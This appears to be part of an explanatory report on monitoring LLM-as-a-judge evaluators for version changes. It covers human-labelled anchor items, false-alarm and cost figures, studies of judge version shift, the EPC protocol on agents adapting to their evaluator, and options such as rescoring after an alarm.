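In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, which raised average scores by up to 0.072. The table shows how many runs detected the change.

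| Anchors | Frequency | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One per 20 live items | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | One per 8 | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | One per 5 | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

In a separate comparison with other methods, Li gives 97% for HelpSteer2 in the last setting. The number of anchors and their frequency change together, so the table doesn't show how much each contributes. Frequency probably matters a great deal, because in the 900 items after the change the judge scores only 45 anchors at a rate of one in 20, compared with 180 at one in five. Even in the best setting, the median delay was about 500 items on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR.

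This test provides little evidence about how well the cause of a change can be identified, because the live monitor detects only falling scores and the new judge raised them. A stricter scoring prompt for the same model was a harder case. It lowered most averages, by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR, so the product appeared to get worse. In half of the 120 runs on each dataset, the product actually got worse at the same time.

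| Guard window | Judge change blamed on the system, HelpSteer2 | Same, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 items | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 items | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

With the widest window, the method gave the intended verdict in 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and all 120 on TL;DR, where the larger shift made the change easier to detect in time. Li's abstract reports 240 out of 240 for TL;DR, but the detailed results cover only 120 runs.

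With too few anchor scores, the method can mistake a change in the judge for a change in the system, which can be worse than missing the change. In runs with an artificial drop of 0.25 in the judge's scores, 50 anchors at one in 20 and a window of 50, the live monitor raised its alarm long before the anchors did. As a result, the method wrongly attributed 98 of 120 judge changes to the system on HelpSteer2 and 112 of 120 on TL;DR. A more sensitive live monitor therefore needs more frequent anchors or a wider window.

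When nothing changed, the anchors raised a false alarm in 2 of 60 runs on each dataset. Li compared this with a z-test on recent anchor scores, repeated at a 5% error rate each time a new score arrived. The z-test raised false alarms in 75% of unchanged streams on HelpSteer2 and 67% on TL;DR. Page–Hinkley, an older method for detecting changes, had few false alarms after calibration on unchanged streams, but detected the lenient judge in only 8% of runs on HelpSteer2 and 40% on TL;DR.

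The main configuration cost about 0.64 times as much as running the strong judge on every item, rising to about 0.7 with the widest window. Anchors account for 0.20 of the 0.64, and most of the rest goes to monitoring the product. A company whose judge already scores every answer would pay only for the anchors. At the earlier prices, 10,000 rounds would need 2,000 extra judge scores for $20, plus 200 human labels for $40.

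These results come from a single-author preprint with two datasets, one stream length and judges from one model family. Human labels can also become outdated. If the company changes its refund policy, a correct judge may start to disagree with the old labels, so someone has to relabel the anchors from time to time.

### Changes that the anchor average misses

The anchors detect a change in bias, but not a bias that was there from the start. If the judge has always overrated B by 0.08, that error is part of the baseline and never raises an alarm. The company can use the labels to roughly estimate the error, by comparing the average gap on A's anchors with the average gap on B's. But with 100 anchors from each and a standard deviation of 0.25, the difference has a standard error of about 0.035, which is too large to show whether a lead of 0.04 is real.

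Averaging over all the anchors can also hide a change that matters for selection. Suppose the new judge scores B's answers 0.08 higher and A's 0.08 lower. If half the anchors come from each assistant, the average gap stays the same. The company can avoid this by keeping separate stakes for A and B. With one score per answer, this requires four stakes instead of two, which raises the threshold at α = 0.1 from 20 to 40. Each assistant's stakes also grow only when the judge scores one of its anchors.

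Real judge changes are often uneven. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) replaced three open-weight judges with newer versions from the same families and compared which research proposals each version scored in the top 30%.

| Replacement | Change in average score (standard deviations) | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
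| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, not clearly different from zero | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Part of this turnover is noise, because the same version also picks a somewhat different top 30% when it scores the proposals again. The version change added 12 percentage points to the turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Gemma's average score hardly moved because the new version was much stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on middling and strong ones. Mistral's average also doesn't clearly show that the new version gave 93% of proposals the same score, even though its written comments still differed between proposals.

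The choice of anchors also affects the measured shift. Gemma's shift was 0.30 standard deviations on 48 anchors but 0.11 on the larger pool. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the anchors understated the shift, at 0.45 compared with 0.73 on the larger pool. The company should therefore draw its anchors from real support requests, both easy and difficult.

A replacement judge can be as accurate as the old one and still introduce a new bias, since its mistakes may all favour B. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no significant difference in accuracy between successive MiniMax releases on three sets of paired answers, but the releases may still differ in bias.

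### Agents that adapt to their evaluator

A selection algorithm learns from its judge, so a change in the judge may also change what the algorithm prefers. The *EPC* protocol (2026) measures this in agents that choose among 11 strategies, each an instruction placed before a task. In each round, the agent draws a strategy according to its current weights and writes an answer. An evaluator compares this answer with one written under a fixed step-by-step instruction. A win adds 0.08 to the strategy's weight and a loss subtracts 0.04. The agent then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

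The protocol has four phases, normally of 30 rounds:

1. The agent trains on text tasks.
2. It starts again and trains on visual tasks.
3. It starts with the weights from the text tasks and trains on visual ones.
4. It starts with the weights from the visual tasks and trains on text ones.

The coupling coefficient measures how much the earlier training still affects the result. For visual tasks, it is the distance between the final weight vectors of phases 2 and 3, divided by the length of the phase 2 vector. For example, if there are only two strategies, and their weights are 0.5 each after phase 2 and 0.8 and 0.2 after phase 3, the coefficient is 0.6. *EPC* treats anything above 0.5 as substantial.

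The protocol's reference values come from earlier experiments. One pair is from Liu (2026), *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the coefficient averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026. In June, with the same dated version of the model, it was exactly zero in all eight runs. Liu attributes this change to an unannounced update.

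The evidence that the model was updated is weak. Liu reached the model through an outside company's gateway, and strong coupling returned on 27 June when he used a different one, so the first gateway may have changed instead of the model. The software may also have failed to read the verdicts. Under the protocol, an unreadable verdict leaves the weights unchanged, so if every verdict were unreadable, every coefficient would be zero.

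*EPC* also has no human labels, and the model that writes the answers is behind an API too. A different coefficient can therefore show that something changed, but not whether the cause was the evaluator, the model writing the answers or the connection. *EPC*'s record-keeping rules are more useful to the support company. They require recording the model's version, the access point, the date, the full prompt and the settings for every measurement, and the share of verdicts that the software couldn't read.

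### After an alarm

When the anchors indicate a new judge, the company first needs to know what kind of change it was. Zhang and Yang propose a check that takes about 200 judge calls on anchors and asks three questions in order:

1. Does the new judge give more than half the items the same score, or fail to separate good items from flawed ones? If so, the company shouldn't use it.
2. Do the old and new judges' rankings agree less than each judge's own rankings do when it scores the items twice? If so, the company should rescore its records or keep the old judge.
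3. Do the judges put more than 10% of items on different sides of the selection threshold? If so, the company should adjust the scale.

Zhang and Yang set these limits after seeing most of their data. They later tested the diagnosis on two more pairs of judges, but did not test every recommended action.

If the company has stored the requests and answers, the simplest fix is to have the new judge rescore all the answers. At $0.01 each, rescoring the 2,000 answers in the opening example costs $20. A then averages 0.77 and B 0.73, so A is ahead again. The company doesn't need to know when the judge changed, which it couldn't tell from an alarm raised several hundred items later. Comparing the old and new scores for the same answers also shows whether the change favours one assistant. If A's scores rose by 0.01 and B's by 0.09, the change favours B by 0.08. Only human labels can show whether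 the old or the new judge is closer to the truth.

If nobody kept the answers, the algorithm can restart. With the noisy judge from the earlier calculation, separating A from B takes about 1,200 new scores. Sending half of those requests to B lowers the total true score by about 24. That loss is small after a real change, but a monitor with frequent false alarms would keep restarting the algorithm before it had enough scores.

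Adjusting the scale makes the old scores usable by converting them to what the new judge would probably have given. Zhang and Yang fitted such a conversion on anchors and used it to predict the new judge's top 30%. For Qwen, the F1 score between the predicted and actual top 30% rose from 0.78 to 0.83. For Gemma, every conversion predicted the new scores less accurately than the unchanged old scores did. A conversion that depends only on the old score can't correct the order of items that the new judge ranks differently.

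A bias correction may also need updating when the judge changes. Suppose the company has been subtracting 0.08 from B's scores, and the new judge overrates B by 0.15 but still scores A correctly. The old correction leaves an error of 0.07, enough to put B ahead. Under the judge errors assumed earlier, estimating the new difference in bias with a standard error of 0.02 takes about 450 audits per assistant, or $180 in total. Audit-corrected scores don't need this new estimate.

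Rescoring also helps when the judge and an assistant may have changed together, the case in which Li's method attributes the change only to the judge. If the same judge scores A's answers from before and after the alarm and A's average still falls, the judge's replacement can't be the cause of that fall. The company can have A answer some of the earlier requests again. If the new answers score lower than the old ones, A has got worse. If they score the same, the requests have probably become harder.
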